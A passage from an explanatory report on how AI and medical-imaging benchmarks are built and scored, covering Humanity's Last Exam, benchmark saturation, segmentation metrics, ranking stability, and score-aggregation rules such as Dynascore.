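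The cost of collecting examples that fool a model is a harder objection to answer. Creating and checking an ANLI example cost about $1.00, against roughly $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, and Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models improved. If annotators fool a model once in ten attempts, the owner has to pay for ten attempts to get one difficult question. Meta AI announced in 2020 that the process "cannot saturate", meaning that it could always be used to tell good models apart. That may be true in principle, but an owner can run out of money to keep collecting examples.

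### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, recently took the same approach with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), for which academic experts wrote the questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors had to try each question on several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, before submitting it. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. The final public set has 2,500 questions.

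GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that such low scores are "partially by design". The task owners had discarded the questions GPT-4o could answer, so its score is poor evidence that it would fail 97% of the questions an expert might ask. The scores are above zero because a model may answer the same question differently on another try.

The filter did produce a hard test. A year later, in February 2026, the top score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard was 38.3%, according to Good Judgment Open's forecasting page *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). By May, the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 46.44%, according to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The filter did not use these newer models, so it did not lower their scores as directly.

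Keeping only the questions that a model fails also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key, and a model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly. The model will be marked wrong on almost all of the 50 faulty questions, along with 190 sound ones. Of the roughly 240 questions kept, about 21% have a wrong answer in the key, up from 5% of those submitted. Reviewers then have to find these errors, but HLE's reviewers were not expected to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

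FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, checked HLE's chemistry and biology questions against published papers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading and released a smaller, vetted set. HLE's makers, Phan and colleagues, had already run a bug bounty inviting the public to report faults. In their response, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public set and about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's may come from how each decided that an answer was wrong. Even 15.4% is large compared with the few points that often separate leading models. The makers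 also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of all 2,500 questions, accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 1,832 questions not accepted as they stood did not necessarily have wrong answers. A question could fail the first check because its wording was ambiguous, and the team revised questions only in subjects where it thought experts could settle the answer, such as mathematics and physics. Still, the eight models the team tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the changes, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

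Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on tests like this one. They used answers from leading models as evidence when deciding which questions were faulty. Human experts made the final decisions, but where they were unsure, the models' answers could have biased the corrections towards answers that models tend to give. An audit by people with no commercial interest in any model, who did not see any model's answers, would be a useful check.

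Several tests now have similar names. In November 2026, for instance, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported results on one called HLE-Diamond. Readers should check which set of questions an "HLE" score refers to before comparing it with another score.

### Which test sets last

HLE's makers wanted hard questions because models were reaching the top of older tests. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML 2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks for language models to find features that help a benchmark last. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models are near the highest score that seems achievable and their scores can no longer reliably separate them.

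Their *saturation index* compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, written as proportions, and n is the number of test questions, then

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The index S runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The uncertainty was 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and S was 0.92. On HLE, the gap was 11.4 points and the uncertainty was 9.3 points, so S was 0.22.

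Akhtar and colleagues counted a saturation index of 0.7 or more as high and 0.9 or more as very high. By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. One was LiveBench, which its owners update regularly to keep its questions out of training data. Its index was 0.99, even though the best models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues would call this *stagnation*, since the leading models have similar scores but may still have room to improve. Better models could again get clearly different scores on the same questions.

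The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n to keep a few very large test sets from dominating the results. This treats the 500 questions in MATH-500 as if there were about 22. With the usual formula, the benchmark's saturation index falls from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues applied the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks remained in the same category. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

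The formula also affects one of the study's main findings, that larger test sets were less saturated. For the same gap between models, a larger test set automatically gives a lower index. More questions do help to separate models, but part of the association between size and saturation comes from how the index is calculated.

Many task owners keep their test answers private in the hope that the benchmark will last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found that private and public benchmarks had similar levels of saturation, and that privacy made no reliable difference after accounting for age and other features. However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Private answers are also harder for models to memorise, a benefit that the saturation index does not measure. If five models all score 90%, the benchmark cannot rank them either way,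 but their scores are less likely to come from memorised answers if the test data is private. This is still a good reason to keep test data private, although repeated submissions can make scores on a private set less reliable too.

The study's results are more encouraging for owners who can afford experts, because expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones. Some, such as the reasoning test ARC-AGI, still separated the best models after years of use. The crowdsourced sets were older on average, which explains part of the difference. Expert-curated sets were also less saturated than crowdsourced sets of similar age, but this may be because experts write harder questions. If so, the benefit depends on the questions' difficulty rather than on who writes them, and owners could get it without hiring experts.

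All of this evidence is observational. Akhtar and colleagues compared existing benchmarks, whose owners had not chosen privacy or expert writers at random. An owner may hide the answers because a benchmark is popular and companies are working hard to beat it. Privacy could then slow saturation while popularity speeds it up, and the two effects could cancel out in the data. The selection of benchmarks may also have affected the results. Those that the team took from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports, so the sample was less likely to include tests that companies quickly abandoned. The team adjusted for age, size and several other features, but could not adjust for everything that influenced the owners.

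A task owner could better test the effect of keeping test questions private by randomly dividing a single new benchmark in half, publishing one half with its answers and keeping the other hidden. Both halves would have the same age, subject and writers, and about the same difficulty. If models later scored higher on the published half, or if only the hidden half still distinguished between the best models, publication would be the likely cause.

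## Choosing the metric

A metric determines which mistakes lose a model marks, and how many. In the pharmacy contest, if the key has "two tablets a day", exact matching gives no marks to either "two tablets" or "three tablets a day". F1, the shared-word metric from the Dynabench settings file, ignores the "a" and gives them 0.80 and 0.67 out of 1. The second answer gets 0.67 because most of its words are right, but its dose is wrong. Neither metric takes into account that only the second answer could lead to an overdose.

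The best evidence on how metrics affect rankings comes from medical image segmentation. A segmentation model marks the pixels of a scan that belong to a structure such as a tumour, and the metric measures how closely the result matches an expert's outline.

### Overlap and boundary errors

The most common segmentation metric, the Dice similarity coefficient, measures overlap:

Dice = 2|P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|)

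where P is the set of pixels the model marked, R is the set the expert marked, and the bars count pixels. A perfect match scores 1, and two areas that do not touch score 0.

The Hausdorff distance measures errors at the boundary. For each point on the model's outline, it takes the distance to the nearest point on the expert's outline. It does the same from the expert's outline to the model's, and keeps the largest distance of all. A single bad point can therefore determine the score. A common variant, HD95, uses the 95th percentile of the distances in each direction, which ignores the largest 5%.

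Suppose a tumour is a square of 10 by 10 pixels, each 1 mm wide. A model called Cedar marks it perfectly but also marks one stray pixel 30 mm away. Another model, Elm, draws the square one pixel too wide on every side.

| | Dice (higher is better) | Hausdorff distance (lower is better) | HD95 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 0.995 | 30 mm | 0 mm |
| Elm | 0.820 | 1.4 mm | 1.4 mm |

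Cedar wins on Dice and HD95, and Elm wins on the Hausdorff distance. HD95 discards Cedar's stray pixel because that pixel is only one of the 37 on Cedar's outlines. Either ranking could be right. If a doctor checks every outline and can delete a stray pixel in a second, Cedar saves more work. If a machine acts on an outline that nobody has checked, a false target 30 mm from the tumour may be worse than a slightly wide margin.

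Dice also depends on the size of the structure. If the tumour were 40 pixels wide, Elm's 1 mm error would give a score of 0.951 instead of 0.820. When a scan also contains a large structure, missing the small ones may barely lower the score. If a scan has one tumour of 1,000 pixels and three of 10 pixels each, a model that finds only the large one misses three of the four tumours but still scores 0.985. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025), in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, warn that a model can get impressive scores on a popular metric while consistently missing small tumours that matter to the patient. They add that overlap metrics capture shape poorly and that boundary metrics may miss holes inside an object.

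Task owners can reduce these problems by using several metrics, but only if the metrics measure different things. Reinke and colleagues mention three competitions between 2018 and 2022 that based their final rankings on two identical metrics. The mistake is easy to make because the same formula is called the F1 score in one field and Dice in another.

Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of pixels two outlines share by the number that either contains. It equals Dice / (2 − Dice). *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the two metrics produce the same ranking, which is always true for a single image but not always for averages over several. For example, a model with Dice scores of 1.0 and 0.5 on two images averages 0.75, and ranks below a model that scores 0.76 on both. But the first model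 has the higher average IoU, at 0.67 compared with 0.61.

### Re-ranking the 2015 segmentation contests

*Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) is the main study of how such choices affect real contests. They surveyed all 150 biomedical image analysis competitions they could find up to the end of 2016, which contained 549 tasks. The organisers used 97 different metrics, about half of them on only one task, and gave no reason for their choice of metric for 77% of tasks. Maier-Hein and colleagues also checked how fully organisers reported their designs, and the medical imaging conference MICCAI used the resulting checklist to review competition proposals.

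To find out how much the choices mattered, Maier-Hein and colleagues asked the organisers of all 14 segmentation competitions held in 2015 for each algorithm's results on each test case, and the organisers of 13 supplied them. The team excluded tasks with fewer than three algorithms or only one test case, and one task whose organisers had argued against the Hausdorff distance. This left 56 tasks to re-rank. By default, the team averaged each algorithm's scores on one metric over the test cases and ranked the averages. It then changed one part of this procedure at a time.

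Switching from the Hausdorff distance to HD95 changed some rankings radically. In one task, the algorithm in tenth and last place moved to first. The team compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of algorithms that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The winner can change even when tau is fairly high. If the last of ten algorithms moves to first and the others keep their order, 36 of the 45 pairs stay in the same order and tau is still 0.6.

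Replacing the mean with the median also changed rankings, in some tasks for almost every team. Suppose one model scores 0.90 on 16 scans and 0.20 on the other four, while its rival scores 0.85 on all 20. The rival has the higher mean (0.85 to 0.76), but the first model has the higher median (0.90 to 0.85) because its four low scores don't affect the median. Ranking the algorithms on each scan and then averaging the ranks also changed the final order.

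Rankings can depend heavily on which annotator's outlines are used. Only four tasks had usable outlines from more than one annotator, which allowed 13 comparisons between pairs of annotators. The two annotators' outlines produced different rankings in 15% of comparisons on Dice, 46% on the Hausdorff distance and 62% on HD95. In the worst case, on the Hausdorff distance, tau was −0.02, meaning the two rankings were essentially unrelated. But ten of the 13 comparisons came from a single task with five annotators, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

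The researchers also used bootstrapping to test how much the rankings depended on which cases were in the test set. For a task with 20 scans, this means drawing 20 at random from those scans, allowing repeats, so a typical sample contains about 13 different scans. They ranked the algorithms on 1,000 such samples per task. The original winner stayed the winner in 21% of tasks on Dice, 11% on the Hausdorff distance and 9% on HD95. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could come first if a single scan was left out, depending on which scan it was.

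The bootstrap figures count the tasks in which first place was stable. A task may well have failed this test because another algorithm came first in a few of the 1,000 samples, so the figures do not show that winners usually lost. Small test sets explain much of the instability. Across the whole survey, the median task had only 20 test cases, so one or two unusual patients could easily affect the result.

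The mean gave more stable winners than the median, and averaging before ranking gave more stable winners than ranking each scan first. This is useful to an owner who has no other reason to prefer one procedure. An owner who wants to know how a model does on a typical patient might still reasonably choose the median and accept a less stable ranking.

### Rules for missing results

Task owners need a rule for test cases where an algorithm returns no result. In the survey, 82% of tasks gave no information about such a rule. Several competitions averaged only the results they received, which lets a team raise its score by withholding poor results. For example, the model that scored 0.90 on 16 scans and 0.20 on four has a mean of 0.76. If its team did not submit results for those four, its mean would rise to 0.90, above its rival's 0.85.

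Maier-Hein and colleagues simulated teams leaving out their worst results by removing every result with a Dice score below 0.5, one algorithm at a time. Of the 419 algorithms that had not won, 25% would have come first. In 9% of the 56 tasks, every team could have won. The simulation used the true scores to decide what to remove, whereas a real team would have to guess. The researchers argue that poor outlines are easy to spot by eye, which is plausible for a large organ but less so for a faint lesion that a model has missed. The 25% is an estimate of how many teams could have cheated successfully, and the study did not find that any had.

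*Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual rule for missing results, which is to give them an unfavourable value, such as 0 for Dice. Withholding the above model's results for its four worst scans would then lower its average to 0.72. If the owner ranks the algorithms on each scan separately, a missing result can be ranked last.

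Missing results are harder to score with the Hausdorff distance because it has no worst possible value. An owner could assign them the length of the image's diagonal, since no error within the image can be larger, but a few missing results would then dominate the average. Reporting the number of failures separately would make this visible.

Owners also need to check what their software does with an empty outline, which a model returns when it finds nothing. In *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024) gave empty outlines to 11 open-source tools. For the Hausdorff distance, some tools returned infinity or an error message, others returned "not a number", and one, seg-metrics, returned 0, which is a perfect score. If the owner's averaging code skips values that are not numbers, the contest ignores missing results even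 though nobody chose that rule.

### One metric, several programs

The tools also disagreed on ordinary outlines. Podobnik and Vrtovec compared them on 80 pairs of tumour outlines from mammograms and 1,559 pairs of organ outlines from head and neck scans. The tools' HD95 values for the same pair could differ by more than 100 mm. Some of the differences between tools were statistically significant, so a researcher could report a significant improvement just by changing software.

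One cause is that tools define HD95 differently. Suppose Cedar marks three stray pixels instead of one, in a column 30 mm from the tumour. Some tools, including MONAI, take the 95th percentile of the distances in each direction and keep the larger, which gives 30 mm. MedPy pools the distances from both directions before taking the percentile, so the stray pixels account for only 4% of them and the result is 0 mm. Plastimatch averages the two directions' percentiles, which gives 15 mm.

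Google DeepMind's tool weights each piece of the outline by its length. A lone pixel has a lot of edge for its size, so even Cedar's original single stray pixel makes up more than 5% of its outline. Cedar's HD95 is then about 30 mm, which changes the winner in the last column of the table above to Elm, although the metric's name and the two outlines are the same.

A later paper, *MeshMetrics* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2025), introduced software that treats the outline as a continuous line or surface rather than a set of pixels. On mammograms, the software's HD95 values were usually close to those from Google DeepMind's tool. They differed from another tool's by about 3 mm on average, but by as much as 84.8 mm on one image. Occasional gaps this large could decide a contest with 20 test cases. A task owner can avoid disputes over software by scoring every entry with one program and publishing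 its version number, but the scores may still not be comparable with those in other papers.

### Metrics Reloaded

Many of the same researchers then wrote *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) to help task owners choose metrics. More than 70 specialists in imaging, statistics, medicine and related fields took part in a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated surveys and revise the proposals until enough of them agree. The process took two and a half years and included five workshops and nine surveys.

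The resulting guidance begins with a "problem fingerprint", a list of facts about the task that affect the choice of metric. For example, the owner records whether exact boundaries matter, how small the structures are, whether experts disagree about the outlines, and whether some images contain nothing to find. Decision trees then lead from these answers to a set of metrics. Two owners with the same kind of scan may end up with different metrics, because planning radiotherapy requires exact contours while tracking cells may require only their centres.

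The general advice for segmentation is to use an overlap metric together with a boundary metric. If the structures are very small, the owner should consider treating the problem as detection and counting how many structures a model finds. If the expert outlines are imprecise, the default boundary metric is the normalised surface distance, which is the share of the two outlines that lies within a chosen tolerance of the other. With a tolerance of 2 mm, Elm would get full marks, since no part of its outline is more than 1.4 mm from the expert's. Cedar would lose a few marks for the stray pixel, however far away it was.

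The experts largely agreed on the final recommendations, with a median of 93% in favour of each part of the decision tree. But Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a set of known "best metrics" to check the guidance against, so they relied on expert agreement, public feedback and worked examples. This is good evidence that the guidance avoids errors that specialists know about, such as using Dice alone for tiny lesions, but weaker evidence that a model chosen with the recommended metrics will be better for patients.

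It is also too early to tell how much the guidance has changed what task owners do. Reinke and colleagues report that more than half of the biomedical competitions between 2018 and 2022 did not justify their metrics, and another quarter justified them as commonly used, but most of these competitions took place before the guidance appeared. Some recent organisers do check their rankings. *FUGC* (2026), a contest in outlining the cervix, computed rankings in five ways and tested their stability with challengeR, the software that Wiesenfarth and colleagues released.

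### How competitors respond to the metric

The choice of metric also affects which models people build. For *Why is the winner the best?*, Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2023) surveyed participants and organisers of all 80 competitions held at two biomedical imaging conferences in 2021. The strategies that winners rated highest included designing a method around the contest's metric. Among participants who used deep learning, 26% trained their models to improve Dice directly, and another 32% combined Dice with a second training objective. A contest that ranks by Dice may therefore favour these models partly because they were trained to improve Dice.

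The statistical evidence that this strategy wins contests is weak. Winners and other participants differed on eight factors, including whether they took the metric into account when tuning a model, but none of the differences remained significant after correction for the number of factors tested. The analysis included only 22 winners, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

The organisers' answers suggest that doing well on the metric often did not solve the underlying problem. They thought that 43% of winning algorithms had exceeded the state of the art, but that only 11% of competitions had solved the problem. Some said their metrics did not reflect what mattered in biology or medicine. In some contests, models had become much better at labelling pixels without finding many more of the objects or patients that doctors care about. An owner who picks the wrong metric may therefore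 produce a misleading ranking and direct a year of work at the wrong problem.

### A forecasting leaderboard with the methods held fixed

Islam and Mohammed (2026) studied the same question for business forecasts in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, dated August 2026. They used 67 months of records from Field Nation, a marketplace where companies hire technicians, to test 24 forecasting methods and one simple reference on the monthly spending of 1,887 customers. The methods ranged from decades-old formulas to large pretrained models. Islam and Mohammed looked most closely at Field Nation's own method, which takes spending in the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent growth.

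They kept the methods and data the same and changed how they scored the forecasts:

| Change in scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| From total spending to each customer's spending | Company's method falls from 2nd of 19 to 23rd of 25 |
| The same change, with identical methods and forecast dates | It falls from 2nd of 19 to 17th of 19 |
| From counting customers equally to weighting them by spending | It rises from 23rd to 20th of 25 |
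| From six-month to twelve-month forecasts | No method moves more than three places |
| From single forecasts to forecast ranges | Methods move by up to 16 places, and the best falls to 11th |

The largest effect came from scoring customers separately. In a typical month, total spending moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. The total moves less because one customer's rise offsets another's fall. Many methods can predict the total, but individual customers' spending is much harder to predict and distinguishes better between methods. When Islam and Mohammed divided the customers into 5, 25, 125 and then 625 groups, the company's method fell further at each step on one of their ranking measures.

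The number of errors in a significance test also mattered. No method was significantly better than the company's on total spending, where there were 126 monthly errors to compare, but 19 methods were on individual customers, where there were 66,068. Even a tiny difference can be significant with that many errors, but these differences were still significant in a stricter test that averaged the errors within each month.

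Changing the error measure had little effect on most methods' positions but changed the winner. DeepAR, a neural network trained on all the customers, came first on the main measure, which penalises large errors heavily. TimesFM 2.5, a pretrained model, came first on a measure based on absolute errors. IMAPA, a method designed for irregular demand, had the best average rank. The gaps were very small, so it would be more accurate to call the three methods roughly equal than to name a different winner for each measure.

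DeepAR's first place also depends on the leaderboard's rule for missing results. DeepAR needs more history than some customers have, so it made no forecast in about 10% of cases, and its score is the average over the rest. Islam and Mohammed disclose this. If customers with short histories are harder to predict, leaving them out improved DeepAR's score.

The main result also appeared in public data. On Walmart sales records from the M5 forecasting competition, a method like the company's ranked first of seven for total sales and last for individual products in each store. On Australian tourism figures, where even the individual series are smooth, it again fell from first to last, but only one of the six other methods was significantly better. This supports the explanation that adding up irregular series hides differences between methods. The rankings for single forecasts and for forecast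 ranges agreed more closely on the Walmart data than on the company's, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.39.

Both researchers work for Field Nation, which approved the publication, and outsiders cannot check the customer records. However, they released their code, and the main finding is unflattering to their employer's forecasting method. They also report that they divided one set of errors by the wrong quantity in an early analysis, which made the company's system for choosing among methods look worse than not choosing at all. After they corrected this, the system was clearly better than not choosing.

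### What an unstable ranking can tell a task owner

The title of Islam and Mohammed's paper says that evaluation choices "decide" the leaderboard. Their results support this for the company's method, but forecasting a company's total income and forecasting each customer's spending are different tasks. A finance director setting a budget should use the ranking for total income, and an account manager should use the ranking for individual customers. The reversal between the two rankings is a problem only if it is unclear which task the leaderboard tests.

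MedPy and MONAI define HD95 differently, but the difference doesn't reflect different clinical needs. If the winner depends on which program calculates HD95, the task owner has no good reason to announce a single winner and should report that the top entries are too close to separate.

*MIRTO* (2026), a protocol for testing models that find abnormalities in brain scans, scores the same models under many defensible combinations of evaluation choices, including the metric. Even with the metric fixed, the order of some similar models flipped in 26% to 34% of the combinations. The choice of metric accounted for 54% of the variation in scores across all the combinations. Different metrics use different scales, though, so much of that variation would have appeared even if every metric had ranked the models identically, and the researchers did not conclude that evaluation mattered more than the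 models.

A ranking that is stable when the test cases are resampled can still change when the metric changes. When Islam and Mohammed repeatedly resampled their customers, the company's method ranked exactly 23rd in 1,992 of 2,000 samples. A bootstrap like the one in the 2018 segmentation study would have shown that ranking to be very stable, yet the method ranked second when they scored total spending. Collecting more test cases reduces the effect of luck but does not fix a metric that measures the wrong thing.

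The stability of a ranking is a poor guide to which metric is right. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* argues that a stable ranking should take precedence over the absolute value of a score when researchers compare methods. That is sensible advice for choosing between two metrics that both suit the purpose, but stability alone is not enough. A leaderboard that listed teams alphabetically would stay the same whatever the test data. In the 2018 study, Dice gave more stable winners than the Hausdorff distance, but a hospital worried about rare, large errors might still need the Hausdorff distance. One algorithm moved from tenth to first under HD95, which showed that its rank was fragile but not which rank it deserved.

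To choose a metric, the task owner needs evidence from outside the contest. A hospital that wants to save its radiologists' time could ask them to correct a sample of tumour outlines from each model, without telling them which model drew which, and record how long they take. The best metric for that hospital would be the one whose ranking of the models most closely matches their ranking by correction time. A hospital that planned to use the outlines uncorrected would need a different experiment, perhaps measuring how much radiation would miss the tumour, and might end up with a different metric.

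## Combining scores into one ranking

A hospital that measures both the overlap and the boundary of tumour outlines gets two scores for each model. If one model is better on both, it ranks first. More often each model is better at something, and the task owner has to decide how much of one quality is worth giving up for another. The owner can convert the scores to a common scale and add them up with weights, or rank the models separately on each metric or dataset and combine the rankings. The right trade-off depends on what people will use the models for, so it can't be determined from the test results alone.

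### Whose preferences a ranking reflects

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, describe the problem in terms of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They treat a leaderboard as a consumer whose utility depends only on a model's rank. An engineer's utility rises with any gain in accuracy, but falls if the model needs more memory, electricity or time to run. Suppose a simple baseline gets 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and a large modern one 92%. Many engineers might want a small model that gets 85%, but the leaderboard gives developers little reason to build it because it would not rank first. Developers may still build such models. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller than the language model BERT and keeps 97% of its language ability.

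Ranking search systems by accuracy alone can hide large differences in cost. In *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*, Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2022) estimated the cost of running several systems on the search benchmark MS MARCO, using the cheapest rented machine that could run each one. SPLADEv2-distil scored 36.9 and cost $3.08 per million searches, while BT-SPLADE-S scored 35.8 and cost $0.07. A ranking by accuracy puts SPLADEv2-distil ahead for its extra 1.1 points, although it costs 44 times as much. The choice of machine also affects the cost. A third system was cheaper to run on a machine with 3.5 times the rental price, because it ran four times faster there.

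On Dynabench, task owners set default weights for both metrics and datasets. Ma and colleagues explain that the owners also picked the one performance metric that counted towards the ranking. The owners chose which datasets counted, too. In sentiment analysis, two datasets counted, while results on Amazon and Yelp reviews appeared on the site but did not affect a model's rank.

### How Dynascore works

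Dynascore, Dynabench's aggregation rule, converts every metric into points of performance. Ma and colleagues calculate the exchange rate from the models already on the leaderboard:

1. Sort the models by performance.
2. For each pair of neighbours, divide the difference in the other metric, M, by the difference in performance, and ignore any minus sign.
3. Average these ratios. The result is the *average marginal rate of substitution*, or AMRS.
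4. Divide each model's value of M by the AMRS.
5. Multiply each converted metric by its weight and add them up.

In symbols, with models x₁ to xₙ in order of performance,

AMRS(M) = average of |M(xᵢ) − M(xᵢ₊₁)| / |perf(xᵢ) − perf(xᵢ₊₁)|

Dynascore(x) = Σ w_M × M(x) / AMRS(M)

Performance needs no conversion, so its rate is 1. By default, performance gets half the weight, and the other metrics share the rest equally. Ma and colleagues chose one half because equal weights for all five metrics would favour useless models that are fast and need almost no memory.

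Suppose a leaderboard has three models and two metrics, performance and throughput (the number of examples a model processes per second). Model A scores 80 on performance and 5 on throughput, B scores 75 and 10, and C scores 60 and 30. From A to B, throughput rises by 5 and performance falls by 5, a ratio of 1. From B to C, throughput rises by 20 and performance falls by 15, a ratio of 1.333. The AMRS is the average of the two ratios, 1.167. With equal weights, A's Dynascore is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 5 / 1.167 = 42.1.

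| Model | Performance | Throughput | Default weights | Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Default weights, after D enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 | 42.1 | **64.9** | **40.0** |
| B | 75 | 10 | 41.8 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| C | 60 | 30 | **42.9** | 53.1 | 30.2 |
| D | 59.9 | 10 | | | 30.0 |

C wins under the default weights, which give performance a weight of 0.5. A wins if the owner raises that weight to 0.8, but 0.52 would be enough, so a small change to the default changes the winner.

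The last column restores the default weights and adds a weak model, D. C and D differ by only 0.1 points in performance but by 20 in throughput, which gives a ratio of 200. This raises the AMRS from 1.167 to about 67.4, so throughput barely affects the combined score. A now ranks first, although nothing about A, B or C has changed.

D is worse than C on both metrics, so C's 0.1-point advantage involved no loss of throughput, but the formula still treats the difference as a trade-off. Ma and colleagues knew that some pairs would not involve a trade-off and adopted this as a working assumption. They also warned that Dynascores change as models enter. Dynascore ignores pairs that are less than 0.0001 apart in performance. Ma and colleagues accepted that a higher threshold would be reasonable, since many datasets are too small for even a difference of 0.1 to be meaningful. With a threshold of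 0.5, the formula would skip the pair C and D, and C would stay in first place.

The same thing happened in the paper's own results. On natural language inference, the model ALBERT scored 0.13 points higher than T5 and used 8.44 gigabytes less memory. When the formula is applied to the published figures, this pair supplies 90% of the sum used to compute the memory average. Including it lowers the value of a saved gigabyte from about 0.7 points of performance to about 0.08.

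Exchange rates also differ between tasks. By the same calculation, a point of fairness counted as much as about 0.2 points of performance on natural language inference and 1.9 on sentiment analysis, before weighting. Dynabench measured fairness by changing names and gendered words in the input and checking whether the model's answer stayed the same, so a program that gives every review the same label scores 100 on fairness. On sentiment analysis, such a program outranked FastText, a small language model, by 57.94 to 57.39, although FastText was 17 points more accurate.

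Dynascore does avoid a fault in a common alternative, which measures how many standard deviations each model is from the average on every metric. T5's memory use was so unusual that this method ranked it below the constant-answer program on inference, even though T5 was more than twice as accurate. Dynascore ranked T5 fourth of seven and the program sixth. A task owner could calculate the exchange rates once, publish them, and change them only on announced dates. This would keep Dynascore's advantage and avoid the jump caused by D.

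### Whether readers change the defaults

Ma and colleagues defend the default weights as a starting point, since readers can change them with a slider and see the new ranking immediately. In their example, shifting weight to throughput and memory raised FastText from last place to third in sentiment analysis, while T5, which uses a lot of memory, dropped out of the top three.

Readers can change the weights, but Ma and colleagues do not report how many visitors moved a slider, and they leave the study of practitioners' preferences to future work. Their exchange rates are also weak evidence of those preferences, because the rates describe the models that developers happened to submit and may not match the trade-offs that readers would accept.

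The reply is also less convincing once D is on the leaderboard. A reader who wants C to beat A then has to give throughput more than 98% of the weight, up from just over 48%. Someone who had already chosen suitable weights would get a different winner with the same weights. People who cite a model's rank in a paper or advertisement will probably cite the default one. Ma and colleagues advise anyone who reports a Dynascore to also state the weights and the other models' scores.

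Task owners could base the default weights on evidence. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking users how much they would pay for a model with a given accuracy and speed, and how much more they would pay to halve the delay. Another option is to infer preferences from the models people actually use, although companies rarely publish usage figures and people may choose without knowing all the facts. A platform could also show visitors different default weights at random and record how many change them. If most visitors keep the weights they are given, the owner's choice strongly affects the rankings people see, even though they can adjust the weights with sliders.

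### Datasets as voters

Many benchmarks use one metric on many datasets, and the owner then has to combine the datasets. Four rules are common:

- The *arithmetic mean* ranks models by their average score.
- The *median* ranks them by their middle score.
- *Mean win rate* takes the share of rivals that a model beats on each dataset and averages it over the datasets. Without ties, it gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that awards points for each place.
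- *Pairwise majority* puts one model above another if it does better on more of the datasets.

The arithmetic mean lets a few high scores make up for many low ones. A model that scores 95 on two datasets and 40 on three others has a mean of 62 and ranks above a rival that scores 55 on all five, even though the rival does better on three of them. The rival has the higher median, but in the 2015 segmentation contests, ranking by the median produced less stable winners than ranking by the mean.

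*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, combines task scores with an adjusted harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply, to reward models that do reasonably well at everything. Under a plain harmonic mean, a model that scores 90 on one task and 10 on another gets 18, while a model that scores 45 on both gets 45. A smaller version, with few examples per task, uses the ordinary average over all examples. A model's rank on the two versions can therefore differ partly because of the aggregation rule.

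Mean win rate and pairwise majority use only the order of the models on each dataset, so they can combine metrics with different scales. They have problems of their own, which an example from Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, illustrates. Three models, here called X, Y and Z, compete on nine tasks:

| Place | Tasks 1–4 | Tasks 5–7 | Tasks 8–9 |
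|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Third | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on six of the nine tasks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five. Each model loses to another by pairwise majority, so none comes first.

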